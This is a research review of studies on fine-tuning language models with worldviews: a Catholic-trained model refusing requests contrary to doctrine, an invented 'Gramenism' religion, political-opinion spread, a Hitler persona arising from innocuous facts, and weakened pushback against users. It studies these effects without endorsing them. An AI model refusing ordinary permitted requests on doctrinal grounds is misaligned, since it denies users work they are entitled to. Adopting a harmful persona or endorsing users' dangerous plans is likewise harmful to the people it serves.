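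Also, a model without Catholic training may not be neutral about Christianity. A reader's comment under the post quotes an essay which says that models trained to be helpful assistants respond more positively to Christian content. According to the essay, this is because the model imagines a very helpful person and stereotypes Christians as helpful. If so, assistant training could account for a small part of the Catholic effect.

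The Gramenist model described below also learned from non-moral refusals, but it was taught a different religion. Asking it the Catholic questions, and asking the Catholic model the Gramenist ones, would have shown whether each model's refusals followed the doctrine it was taught. The post reports no such test, although most of what the test required was already available.

*Base LLMs refuse too* found that base models already refuse some requests, so the refusal rate of a model trained only on ordinary answers matters too. Nobody has reported how often the Mistral model would refuse these 40 questions after such training.

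### Why non-moral refusals might help

The author describes the non-moral refusals as a "bridge" between stating a moral belief and refusing on moral grounds. The author's explanation, given earlier, is that answering everything implies an unusually compliant character.

I think this explains the 80% better than it explains the 17%. Declining an unclear question is evidence of a firmer character, as in the example of the two vegetarians. But the comparison model's data, as the post describes them, consisted of clear factual questions and questions about the faith, which a firm person would also answer. Removing the non-moral refusals therefore took away evidence of firmness without adding evidence of unusual compliance.

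A sharper test would keep the same unclear questions and replace the refusals with helpful guesses. If the author's explanation is right, a model trained on those guesses should refuse even fewer contrary questions than the comparison model did. Keeping the guesses as short as the refusals would also control for response length.

The reader who quoted the essay gave an explanation similar to the author's. On this view, an assistant, a Catholic and a person who refuses when appropriate combine naturally into an assistant that refuses to act against Catholic teaching. The first model had all three, while the comparison model lacked the person who refuses.

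The non-moral refusals contained most of the passages in which the assistant identified itself as an AI, so besides teaching the model to refuse, they may have made it act more like the chatbots in its pretraining text. A single line describing an assistant had that kind of effect on Pythia's refusals. An experimenter could check for this by adding answers in which the assistant calls itself an AI and then helps.

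Another possibility is that the Mistral base model was already somewhat inclined to refuse. Training on 6,000 examples in which the assistant always answers might have suppressed that inclination, and the 600 refusals in the bridge might have preserved part of it. The 17% would then be what remained.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives this reading some support. The study trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to separate harmful from harmless requests in a safety-trained model, then applied them to 138 fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning did not erase the signal at the request itself, so a model could start helping with harmful requests while still distinguishing them from harmless ones. However, the more a model's compliance with harmful requests had risen, the less of the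 original separation remained overall (rank correlation −0.87).

Those models had safety training and the Mistral base model did not, so the comparison is loose. Even so, it makes it plausible that the comparison model recognised many of the questions as contrary to Catholic teaching and answered them anyway. Asking the original base model the same 40 questions, with a few ordinary answers in the prompt to set the format, would show whether fine-tuning had lowered its refusal rate.

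Finally, the bridge could work by making all kinds of refusal more likely, like the single control knob described in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. The main model refused 8% of unrelated questions, which is little sign of such an effect. But without the comparison model's refusal rate on the same questions, we can't tell whether the bridge raised the rate at all.

### An invented religion

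One weakness of using Catholicism as a test is that the pretraining text probably contains thousands of examples of Catholics refusing to do things their Church forbids. The model could have learned the link between the beliefs and the refusals from those examples. The paper therefore uses a made-up religion that no one in the pretraining text could have followed.

Gramenism takes its name from *gramen*, the Latin for grass. Its God is the Eternal Blade, whose life runs through all grasses and who has a threefold nature of Root, Blade and Seed. Evil enters the world through monoculture, which breaks the commandment of "Unity in Diversity". Gramenists don't eat bread or drink alcohol made from a single grain, and they avoid regularly eating alone. They abhor lawns of a single grass and prefer something closer to a prairie.

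The author wrote several catechisms with help from language models, then produced about 2,000 questions for DeepSeek to answer as a believer. The fine-tuned model had to learn everything about Gramenism from these answers, including its history, its rules and the reasons for them. To teach the doctrine rather than particular phrases, the author varied the questions, the wording of the catechisms, and the believers' characters and writing styles.

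None of the answers was a refusal on Gramenist grounds, but some came fairly close. The questions included challenges such as whether a believer really has to obey a particular food taboo. A firm yes is not a refusal to help, but the assistant is holding its position against a reluctant user, which is somewhat closer to refusing than the phrase "no refusals" suggests.

The training mix had the same proportions as before but twice as many examples, about 12,000. The resulting model refused about 60% of the requests that went against Gramenist principles. It answered most unrelated questions normally, though its answers occasionally included Gramenist beliefs.

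The Gramenist rate is lower than the Catholic one, as persona selection predicts for an unfamiliar religion. But the difference may not be real. If there were also about 40 Gramenist questions, the 95% interval for the Gramenist rate of 60% is 45–74%, and the gap between the two religions could be between 0 and 38 points. One set of questions may also have been harder than the other.

Even if the gap is real, the model may just have learned the doctrine badly. In one failure, it provided a recipe for single-grain bread and wrote as if Gramenists loved such bread. The author thinks that misunderstandings like this explain some of the failures, and that about five times as much training data would have been ideal.

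The belief explanation predicts this kind of mistake, since the model acted on the doctrine as it misremembered it. But this is only one example, and a character who had misunderstood Gramenism would make the same mistake. One could learn more by first asking the model to state each rule, then counting refusals only for the rules it stated correctly. If the Gramenist refusal rate matched the Catholic one, poor knowledge of the doctrine would explain the whole gap. If a gap remained, it would suggest that having read about real believers helps a model refuse.

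The model can't have copied the refusals of Gramenists, because there were none to copy, but it may have drawn on how religious people in general behave. The pretraining text has plenty of believers who keep food laws and decline to break them, and "our faith forbids single-grain bread" fits that pattern closely. A less familiar kind of doctrine would test this better, perhaps one with rules only about things that real religions don't commonly regulate.

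The made-up religion also makes the missing comparison less of a problem. A model not trained on Gramenism would have no obvious reason to refuse a bread recipe, even if it had learned to refuse unclear questions. When the Gramenist model refuses to give one, the worldview is probably the reason. Refusals of questions that mention Gramenist terms are weaker evidence, because a model trained to decline unclear questions might refuse them if it doesn't recognise the word "Grameus".

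At least some of the Gramenist model's refusals had plainly religious grounds. In one, the model objected to insulting the sacred wisdom of Grameus. It also cited "harmful or misleading information". Neither reason appeared in the training refusals. The second sounds much more like a stock chatbot than a Gramenist, which suggests that the model learned some of its way of refusing from chatbot responses in its pretraining text.

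The post reports no Gramenist model trained without non-moral refusals. The evidence that the bridge matters therefore comes only from the Catholic experiment.

### What counts as a refusal

The three labels don't capture some relevant differences between replies. A model can help while objecting, as in the reply that upheld Catholic standards and still counted as an acceptance. It can also refuse for a reason unrelated to its worldview.

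Pattison and colleagues dealt with the first problem by using almost the same three labels (helps, hard refusal and deflection) and separately recording whether the model recognised the reasons against the rule in question. A similar score for the Catholic model would record whether each reply expressed a Catholic objection, whatever the model then did. It would show whether the comparison model had missed the conflict or had noticed it and helped anyway.

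Researchers can address the second problem by labeling the reason for each refusal. Von Hagen and co-authors (2024) distinguish refusals of tasks a model cannot do from refusals of tasks it should not do, and argue that existing datasets often cover only the second kind. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) similarly sorts refusals to answer questions about images into those based on missing evidence, those based on safety, and those with no clear reason. It also counts a reply as an attempted answer if it commits to an answer anywhere, even if it contains refusal language.

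The reasons for refusing matter especially here because the author deliberately taught the model to refuse on non-moral grounds. If the Catholic model declined a contrary question by calling it unclear, the judge would have counted that as a refusal, but it would be weak evidence of Catholic morals. The author doesn't report how many of the 80% were refusals of this kind.

It also relies on a single model judge. The author doesn't consider such judges particularly reliable but says the 80% matched the impression from reading the replies. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) chose its judge more carefully. People labelled a subset of the answers, and the researchers picked the judge whose labels correlated best with the human labels. They also found that models sometimes fail to recognise their own refusals, which is a reason not to let a model judge itself.

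Judge error is unlikely to explain the gap between the two Catholic models. The gap would disappear only if the judge had mislabelled about 25 of the 80 answers, all in the direction that favours the author's conclusion. The 17% figure is less certain because it comes from only about seven refusals, so three or four wrong labels could halve it.

Over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, needs the same care. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) measured it with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that often resemble harmful ones, and counted full and partial refusals separately. It also tested how assigning a role in the system prompt changed the rate of full refusals. The philosopher role made little difference, the tax accountant role raised the rate modestly, and the tax evader role raised it most. A tax evader is not the strictest of these characters, so a persona can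 make a model refuse more without giving it stricter morals.

The Catholic model's 40 unrelated questions were probably an easier test than XSTest, since the author chose them to have no connection to Catholicism. They can show that the model still answers most questions, but they are a poor test of whether it reacts to words alone. A better test would use innocent questions that share vocabulary with forbidden requests, such as a nurse asking which drugs interact with a contraceptive pill or a historian asking how a medieval heresy spread.

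### Larger models and deployed assistants

Neither experiment appears to have a published replication. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* looked for a link between worldviews and refusals across many models, but it changed the worldviews with prompts rather than training. Its three strongest correlations were picked from 39 dimensions, and its significance tests did not correct for that selection. These correlations are a reason to investigate further but add little support for the Catholic result.

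All the post's results come from two small models. In the Catholic experiment, the 12-billion-parameter model had a higher refusal rate than the 4-billion-parameter one, and the rate rose with more training examples. The author expects this kind of generalisation to become easier as models grow. That is plausible, particularly for Gramenism, where a larger model might have remembered the doctrine better. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

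The experiment shows that a model deliberately trained on a coherent worldview can go from stated beliefs to refusals. The author does not claim that today's chatbots refuse requests because of their moral beliefs. Developers usually want a looser collection of refusals, some for corporate reasons, some for AI safety and some from real ethical concern. The author expects that many of the refusals trained this way are rote behaviours with no ethical core.

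## Training on narrow opinions and testing other topics

Researchers have studied whether training that changes a model's opinions on one topic also changes its opinions on others. This question is close to that of the Catholic and Gramenist experiments but has been studied in more depth. The best of these studies uses hundreds of test questions and includes a comparison model trained on balanced answers. The studies measure the opinions a model expresses and, in one case, how firmly it corrects a mistaken user, but none counts refusals of contrary questions.

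### Partisan answers on a single topic

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment that trained models on opinions about one topic and tested them on others. They used GPT-4 to generate about 6,000 opinion questions on six American political topics, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers with the same topic and leaning, leaving out questions that also touched on another of the six topics. GPT-4 classified the trained models' answers as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning, and the score was the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones.

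Before training, 56.5% of GPT-3.5's answers about science leaned left and 4.8% leaned right, for a score of −0.517. After training on right-leaning answers about race, with no examples about science, 6.0% leaned left and 40.5% leaned right, for a score of 0.345.

Small amounts of data were often enough to shift a model's political views. After training on 100 right-leaning answers about gender, Llama-2-7B moved well to the right on economics and race, but hardly at all on immigration. A thousand partisan answers still had a substantial effect when Chen and colleagues mixed them with 52,000 ordinary ones.

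These shifts are probably larger than an ordinary user would see, because the prompt template for the answers included an instruction to reflect "a distinct political ideology". A model that must pick a side may switch sides after a fairly small change in its leaning.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, used the same data to look for a mechanism. They compared left-trained and right-trained versions of four small models and found that about 4% of the neurons they examined differed strongly on all six topics. Copying the activity of these neurons from a right-trained model into the original model moved its answers to the right across topics. Freezing them during training reduced the spread to other topics by only 20% on average, so most of the spread doesn't seem to depend on changing those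 neurons.

### Economics without party politics

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, asked whether training data that a company might reasonably use can make a model partisan, as partisan data does. They compiled 200 technical economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base, and had Claude Opus 4 answer each in three ways. The right-leaning answers stress efficiency, incentives and the failures of government. The left-leaning ones stress market failures and inequality, and the balanced ones read like a textbook. All are in dry academic prose, and the instructions ruled out parties, politicians and culture-war topics.

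The researchers reviewed every answer, and all the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation check. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of 200 answers. The training examples had no system prompt, so the answers were not labeled with the perspective they took.

Graham and colleagues call the resulting spread "ideological generalisation" and measure it in two ways. Breadth is the range of topics on which the model's leaning changes. A model judge gives each answer a lean score from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). The shift on a question p is the difference between the average scores of repeated answers:

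Δ(p) = average score of the trained model on p − average score of the untrained model on p

A topic's shift is the average shift across its questions. A negative shift means a move to the right, which is the opposite of Chen and colleagues' convention.

On criminal justice, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.65 before fine-tuning, somewhat left of the midpoint. Right-leaning economics training lowered that average by 0.32 to about 0.33, which is about as far right of the midpoint as the original average was left of it.

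Amplification is the part of a shift that goes beyond what few-shot prompting produces. For this comparison, the researchers gave the untrained model a system prompt containing five of the training examples and an instruction to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics.

Amplification = Δ(trained model) − Δ(prompted model)

In the criminal justice comparison, the trained model shifted by −0.31. The five right-leaning examples moved the prompted model by +0.11, to the left. The amplification is therefore −0.31 − 0.11 = −0.42, which is larger than the trained model's shift because the prompt moved the model left instead of right.

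### How far the opinions spread

Right-leaning economics training moved the lean score on other topics by an average of −0.186, and left-leaning economics training moved it by an average of +0.168. On the ten main ideological topics, which include the environment, medicine, education and cultural taste, the average shift was about 0.20 in each direction, and the score on every topic moved significantly in the expected direction.

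Answers to everyday questions also shifted, for example by −0.18 and +0.16 on consumer preferences. Answers to a control set on hobbies and practical skills, with questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, shifted much less, by −0.02 and +0.05.

Balanced training also moved the model to the right, by about 0.05 on the ten topics. Graham and colleagues take this to mean that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual views. It could also mean that the model had learned to be more even-handed. The untrained model averaged 0.58 on these topics, so the shift brought it closer to the neutral midpoint of 0.50. On new economics questions, the balanced model averaged 0.50.

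The balanced model is a better baseline than the untrained one because it had the same amount of training, in the same style, as the left- and right-leaning models. Compared with the balanced model, training on right-leaning answers moved the model by about −0.15, and training on left-leaning answers moved it by about +0.25.

The baseline matters even more for extreme views. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts to draw out extreme right-wing statements and had a judge score the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. The untrained model scored 0.09 and the right-leaning economics model 0.28, but the balanced model also scored 0.28. In a second run, with five answers per prompt, the untrained model scored 0.14, the right-leaning model 0.40 and the balanced model 0.29. Something other than right-leaning content therefore caused a good part of the increase. One possible cause is that academic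 training makes the model treat a loaded question as a technical one.

### Other ways of measuring the shift

GPT-4.1 produced the original scores, so the researchers had three other models judge the same answers. For the shifts that were significant under the original judge, the new judges agreed on the direction 97–99% of the time, but they agreed less on the size. Across the four judges, the average shift ranged from −0.14 to −0.21 for right-leaning training and from +0.15 to +0.24 for left-leaning training, so it is hard to say which had the larger effect.

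Graham and colleagues also ran tests that don't need a judge. In one, the model chooses between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option on 159 questions. Another, OpinionsQA, uses 1,506 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans to measure whether the model's answers are closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. A third is the Political Compass, a public questionnaire that places people on an economic scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The table also includes a repeat of the judged test on Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model.

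| Measure | Untrained | Right-leaning economics | Balanced economics | Left-leaning economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged shift on ten topics | – | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Share of left-leaning choices | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| OpinionsQA: similarity to Democrats minus similarity to Republicans | +0.047 | +0.008 | +0.034 | +0.072 |
| Political Compass, economic scale | −8.38 | −4.00 | −3.50 | −10.00 |
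| Judged shift, Gemma-3 12B | – | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.09 |

The forced-choice figures are averages over both orders of the options. In the original version, the right-leaning option always came first. Reversing the order changed the right-leaning model's majority choice on 40% of the questions, compared with 18% for the untrained model. Averaging over the two orders reduced the right-leaning model's apparent shift from −0.38 to −0.27, which is still large.

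The movement on OpinionsQA is small, partly because the average hides differences between subjects. On the 2020 survey about guns, the left-leaning model scored +0.21 and the right-leaning one −0.03, while on trust in science they hardly differed. The answer format may also matter, because the judge was instructed to look for implicit signals such as framing and emphasis, which a multiple-choice answer doesn't contain. Some of the shift the judge found may therefore be a change in how the model discusses a topic, with little change in the position it takes.

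On the Political Compass, the balanced model ended up slightly further right than the right-leaning model. Balanced training also produced a larger rightward shift than right-leaning training on Gemma, so right-leaning content seems to have added nothing on this measure. The evidence for left-leaning training is more consistent, because the left-leaning model ended up to the left of both the untrained and balanced models on every measure in the table.

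The style of the training answers also affected the measures differently, so a weak effect on one kind of answer does not rule out a strong effect on another. When the researchers rewrote the right-leaning answers in a conversational assistant style, the judged shift shrank from −0.20 to −0.13, but the model's share of left-leaning choices fell further, to 0.33, and its Political Compass score crossed to the right, to +1.38.

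*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) found that training a model to pick survey answers on one topic brought its answers closer to human opinion on nearly all the other topics, but did not visibly change its free-form answers. This is probably because the training data consisted only of option letters. A change in the opinions a model expresses in prose might likewise fail to carry over to its refusals.

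All the confidence intervals in the economics study reflect variation between test questions. The researchers trained one GPT-4.1 model per dataset, so the study doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. On Gemma, the right-leaning result ranged from −0.020 to −0.039 depending on the adapter size and the length of training.

### Music, office advice and ordinary data

Graham and colleagues also trained models on musical taste, which has a much looser connection with politics. One dataset contains answers to 100 casual questions about music in the voice of a country fan, and another contains answers to the same questions in the voice of a fan of pop, indie and hip-hop. Neither mentions parties or policies. Averaged over the ten ideological topics, training on the country fan's answers moved GPT-4.1 by about −0.22 and training on the other fan's moved it by about +0.15,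 which is similar in size to the effects of the economics data.

This result favours persona selection over the idea that opinions spread mainly to questions resembling the training data. A question about prison sentences has little in common with one about road-trip songs, but the same kind of person might have typical answers to both. Six other models labelled the music answers without knowing their source and often called them neutral. When they picked a side, it was the intended one 91% of the time, so the link between musical taste and politics seems to be common in pretraining text. The answers aren't completely free of values, though, as one recommends songs for children with lyrics "that aren't filthy".

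A different pair of music datasets had less consistent effects. Training on the views of a classical-music snob moved the model left on some topics and right on others, for an average shift of only about −0.03. That also fits persona selection, since a snobbish music professor could hold almost any political views.

Word associations probably also play some part. The researchers asked the economics models to choose between physical directions, such as turning left or right at a fork. The model without this training picked the option associated with "right" 47% of the time, the right-leaning model 54% and the left-leaning model 42%. The difference extended to port and starboard, although a preference for starboard doesn't follow from free-market economics.

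The effect also appeared with three datasets of more realistic material. Fifty answers in the style of a workplace consultant moved the model by +0.152, about 90% of the effect of the left-leaning economics data. However, some of these answers take positions on contested issues such as pronouns, so they are more openly political than the label "workplace advice" suggests. Sixty-two answers on practical finance, in left-leaning and right-leaning versions, had 78% and 73% of the effect of the academic economics data. Question-and-answer pages from real think tanks moved the model by −0.07 and +0.11, so the effect does not depend on text written by another language model, though these pages are openly about policy.

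Mixing in ordinary data reduced the spread to other topics, but not equally for the two models. After the researchers added 200 everyday and coding examples to the 200 economics ones, the left-leaning model's average shift halved, from +0.20 to +0.10, and the shift was still significant on all ten topics. The right-leaning model's average shift shrank to −0.02 and was significant on only two topics. GPT-4.1 leans left to begin with, so training on ordinary answers it had written itself may have moved it back towards its usual views.

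This is relevant to the Catholic experiment, in which nearly half the training examples were ordinary answers. A model can still adopt a worldview with that many ordinary answers mixed in, but the result may depend on how far the worldview is from the model's starting point. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, covered in a later section, looks across many datasets for patterns in this kind of spread.

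### Training compared with prompting

On new economics questions, prompting moved the model nearly as much as training did. Five right-leaning examples in the prompt moved it by −0.21, compared with −0.26 for training. Left-leaning examples moved it by +0.17, compared with +0.24 for training.

The two sides differed sharply on other topics. The results below are averages across the ten ideological topics, calculated from the paper's figures for each one.

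| Leaning of the examples | Shift from training | Shift from five examples in the prompt | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −0.20 | −0.01 | −0.19 |
| Left | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.04 |

For left-leaning views, prompting produced about three-quarters of the shift, and on three of the ten topics training added nothing measurable. For right-leaning views, prompting had almost no effect outside economics, although the prompt told the model to apply the same perspective to everything. On several topics, including criminal justice, the right-leaning prompt moved the model slightly left. Graham and colleagues say that prompting shows the direction of the spread and that training pushes it further, which describes the left-leaning results well but not the right-leaning results on those topics.

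The difference may arise because GPT-4.1 already leans left, so left-leaning examples reinforce its existing tendency while right-leaning ones have to overcome it. The researchers also suggest that prompting can't override safety training. In both cases, training would matter most when the new worldview conflicts with the model's habits, as a Catholic or vegetarian one often would.

Other comparisons gave similar results, with one exception. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) found that fine-tuning three models made them much better at expressing a range of political positions, while explicit prompts brought only minor improvements. The exception is a test Graham and colleagues ran on another team's data, in which a model claims to be conscious. The fine-tuned model expressed each of 20 related attitudes 31.5%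 of the time on average, compared with 27.4% for a model given ten examples in its prompt and 82.3% for a model simply told to pretend to be conscious. Telling a model which character to play can therefore have a stronger effect than training it on that character's answers, perhaps because the model then exaggerates the part.

### When opinions move in no clear direction

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, used even narrower datasets. He trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name teams from the American South when asked for its favourite sports team, and another to name teams from coastal states. Each dataset had just under 100 examples, and each answer was only a team name. Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal.

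He then asked both models nine questions chosen in advance, such as how much they supported gay marriage or immigration on a scale from 0 to 9. Their opinions changed, but not as he had predicted. The two models gave similar answers to most questions, and neither leaned clearly to one side. For example, both became more supportive of gun rights, and both supported abortion.

The trained models' answers also became less certain. The original model put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while the trained models spread theirs more widely. When Terry asked them to explain their more radical answers, they sometimes contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. He suggests that the training may have made the models less coherent or taught them to express opinions where the original model would deny having any. A third model, trained to name a favourite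 colour or fruit, would help test both ideas.

In the music data, a country fan's answers include reasons and a way of talking, whereas the name of a team reveals little about the person who supports it. If training selects a character, a list of teams provides little information for selecting one. The study also shows why a change in opinions doesn't prove that a worldview has spread. If Terry had trained only the Southern model, he might have taken its support for gun rights as confirmation of his hypothesis.

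### Facts that imply an identity

Some narrow datasets do identify a character precisely. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described "weird generalisation", in which training on a narrow and often harmless dataset changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. The model trained on archaic bird names is one of their examples. Another was trained on harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his birthplace and his taste in music. No single fact identified him, but the model took on his identity and gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

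Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, found that facts in the prompt can do the same without any training. They gave Llama 3.3 70B varying numbers of these facts, then asked it five questions about its identity, such as its name and birthplace, 20 times each. They also asked it five open questions on other subjects and had a judge score the answers' alignment from 0 to 100.

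The model identified as Hitler more often as the number of facts increased, following an S-shaped dose-response curve. It did so in about half its answers after six facts and in nearly all of them after 15. Its alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53 over the same transition. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74.

Bayes' rule, which gave persona selection its mathematical form, also explains why the change is so abrupt. Each new fact multiplies the odds that the speaker is Hitler and not an assistant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds start at one in a million and that each fact is ten times as likely to come from Hitler. After six facts the odds are even:

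10⁻⁶ × 10⁶ = 1

The probability rises from about 9% after five facts to about 91% after seven. If fine-tuning works in a similar way, a slightly larger dataset could produce a persona that barely appears with a smaller one.

Adopting an identity only partly determined how a model behaved. Once GPT-4.1 had enough facts, it identified itself as Hitler in about 90% of its answers, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Llama's score fell to between 20 and 30 with 32 facts. A model that calls itself a Catholic might likewise keep much of an ordinary assistant's willingness to help.

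Three of the original datasets (German cities, Israeli dishes and archaic bird names) produced essentially no change of persona, even with 90 examples in the prompt. Berczi and colleagues suggest that prompting works only if the facts point to a coherent character who is well represented in the pretraining text. But fine-tuning on the bird names did change the model, so training can have effects that the same examples in a prompt do not.

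More training also made a persona harder to override. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts, then filled the prompt with answers from an ordinary AI assistant. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five.

In a further experiment, a model was trained to show the persona only when a question carried a special tag. Assistant answers with the tag reduced how often the model identified as Hitler from 60% to zero, but untagged ones raised it to 72%. A persona can therefore be strong in one context and absent in another, so a refusal test could miss it if the test's format differs from that of the training data.

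One reader who tried to repeat the prompting experiment found that Llama often noticed the pattern and described the person instead of speaking as them. Berczi and colleagues replied that prompted personas are largely role-play, and that their early experiments suggest fine-tuned ones go deeper. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses similar biographical prompts to test whether a persona changes what a model internally treats as true.

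### Correcting a user

Of these studies, Graham and colleagues' test of pushback comes closest to testing refusals. They wrote 40 messages in which a user describes a dangerous belief or plan, such as skipping cancer treatment. A judge scored each reply from 0, for fully endorsing the user's view, to 1, for firmly correcting it. The models they tested included some trained on 100 answers about food safety.

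| Training data | Pushback score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.74 |
| Accurate food-safety answers in a scientific style | 0.82 |
| Accurate food-safety answers in the tone of a wellness magazine | 0.58 |
| False food-safety answers | 0.10 |
| Sales advice for food supplements | 0.59 |

The fall to 0.58 is the most interesting result, because the training answers were accurate and only their tone suggested a less scientific outlook. The result for the model trained on false answers is harder to interpret, because its accuracy on a set of school maths problems also fell by 16 percentage points, while all the other models stayed within one point of the original.

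Training on topics other than wellness can also lower pushback. Right-leaning answers on practical finance reduced it to 0.51. The academic version of right-leaning economics raised it to 0.82, so political leaning doesn't explain the drop. With only 40 messages and one trained model per dataset, some of these differences may be due to chance.

The wellness tone also spread to subjects where it had no obvious relevance. Scores rose by 0.24 on general science questions and by 0.27 on control questions about hobbies and practical skills, on a scale from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous). This looks more like a general change of style than a set of beliefs the model applies where relevant.

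Pushback also differs from refusing a contrary question, because a model can correct a user and still help. The untrained model already resisted most of these dangerous plans, so lower pushback shows a model becoming more agreeable, whereas the Catholic model began to decline requests that most chatbots accept. A contrary question for the wellness model would be a request for a leaflet in favour of pasteurised milk, and for the right-leaning economics model it might be a request for a speech calling for rent control. Graham and colleagues have released their training data, so other researchers could retrain the models and count how often they decline such requests, with the balanced model as the baseline.

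## Training on beliefs about the self

A model trained on political or religious opinions might decline a request that conflicts with them, while a model trained to describe itself as incapable might decline because it doubts it can do what the user asks. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events. The models trained on an incapable person's reactions became much more likely to choose "I don't know" than those trained on a capable person's, even on questions both could answer correctly.

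### Beck's model and the training data

Wu and colleagues took their predictions from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, which traces a person's reactions to a few core beliefs about the self. *Measuring Cognitive Errors Using the Cognitive Distortions Scale (CDS)* gives the example of a man whose friend doesn't answer his greeting. He thinks "she doesn't care about me", an automatic thought, meaning a quick, surface-level reaction. This thought may come from an intermediate belief, such as the rule that friends stop caring about people who let them down, which may in turn come from the core belief that he is unlovable. In Beck's model, the core belief also affects what he notices and remembers, how he explains events and how he copes.

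If language models work similarly, training on automatic thoughts alone should change the other levels too. The researchers chose six core beliefs in three opposed pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. They combined 173 everyday situations, adapted from clinical cases, with questions such as "What went through your mind?" GPT-4o wrote brief first-person reactions as someone holding each belief, which gave 343 examples per belief (342 for lovable). The situations and questions were the same for all six beliefs. Words that name a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions.

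The experiments used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, all already trained as assistants. Each belief had its own LoRA adapter. During training, the system prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor.

### Measuring a belief without generating text

To measure the other levels, clinicians wrote an inventory of 96 situations, 12 for each of eight levels of Beck's model. Each situation has a question and six possible replies, one per belief. Nine clinical raters who didn't know the intended answers matched 79.5% of the replies to the right belief, compared with 16.7% for guessing. When 515 adults took a shorter Chinese version, those above the usual cut-off for depression chose negative replies on 36.4% of items, and the others on 18.8%.

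The models didn't write any answers. The researchers instead calculated how probable each model found each reply, averaged over its tokens:

score(reply) = (1 / number of tokens) × sum of log P(token | question and earlier tokens)

Each reply's score is its length-normalised log-likelihood, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities divided by the number of tokens. The reply with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers a reply's total probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives each token of a 10-token reply a probability of 0.20 and each token of a 20-token reply a probability of 0.25. The sums are −16.1 and −27.7, which favour the short reply only because it is short. The averages are −1.61 and −1.39, which favour the long reply because each of its tokens is more likely.

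The main analysis covers 60 items at five levels: core beliefs, intermediate beliefs, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. It leaves out the trained level and two others, emotions and responses to contrary evidence, because their questions overlapped with the training material.

### How far the beliefs spread

Training shifted all ten models towards the trained belief at all five levels. Before training, the models chose each belief on an average of 16.7% of items, because they picked one of six replies on every item. After training, they chose the trained belief on an average of 31% to 41% of items, depending on the model, which is a shift of 14 to 24 percentage points.

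The cross-level ratio compares this spread with the effect on the level the researchers trained:

cross-level ratio = shift at untrained levels / shift at the trained level

For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio was 23.3 / 23.6, or 0.99, so the other levels moved about as much as the trained one. Across the ten models, the ratio ranged from 0.70 to 1.38.

A model could also score well on these measures by becoming more negative in general. The identity share checks for this. It is the fraction of a model's replies of the trained polarity (negative for incapable, positive for capable) that expressed the trained belief. A model that had only become more negative would divide its negative choices evenly among the three negative beliefs, for an identity share of 33.3%. The actual shares were 46% to 52%, so the change was partly specific to the trained belief and partly general. Training on unlovable reactions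 raised choices of worthless by 13.7 points, more than the 9.5 points for unlovable. The clinical raters had often confused these two beliefs as well.

### Testing simpler accounts

Adapters trained on neutral reactions to the same situations did not reproduce the effect. In every comparison across three models, the model chose a belief more often with that belief's adapter than with the neutral one. But neutral training also raised choices of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points, and training on worthy reactions raised them by only 5 to 17 points more than neutral training did.

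Similarity in wording explains some of the shift. In Llama-3.1-8B, the third of items whose matching replies most exceeded the alternatives in similarity to the training text shifted by 39 points, but the third with the smallest advantage still shifted by 15. No inventory reply appeared verbatim in the training data, and only 1.7% shared a five-word sequence with it.

The researchers then compared several descriptions of the changes by how well they predicted a model left out of the analysis. A description based only on positivity or negativity explained 30% of the variation. Adding the trained belief raised this to 40%, and adding the opposite belief from the same pair raised it to 42%. The last result is a little odd, because it means training on incapable reactions also made capable replies more likely relative to other positive replies. The models may have partly learned to talk about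 competence, whether high or low. The effect of the trained belief was about twice as large as that of the opposite belief, and it remained after the researchers controlled for similarity in meaning to the training text.

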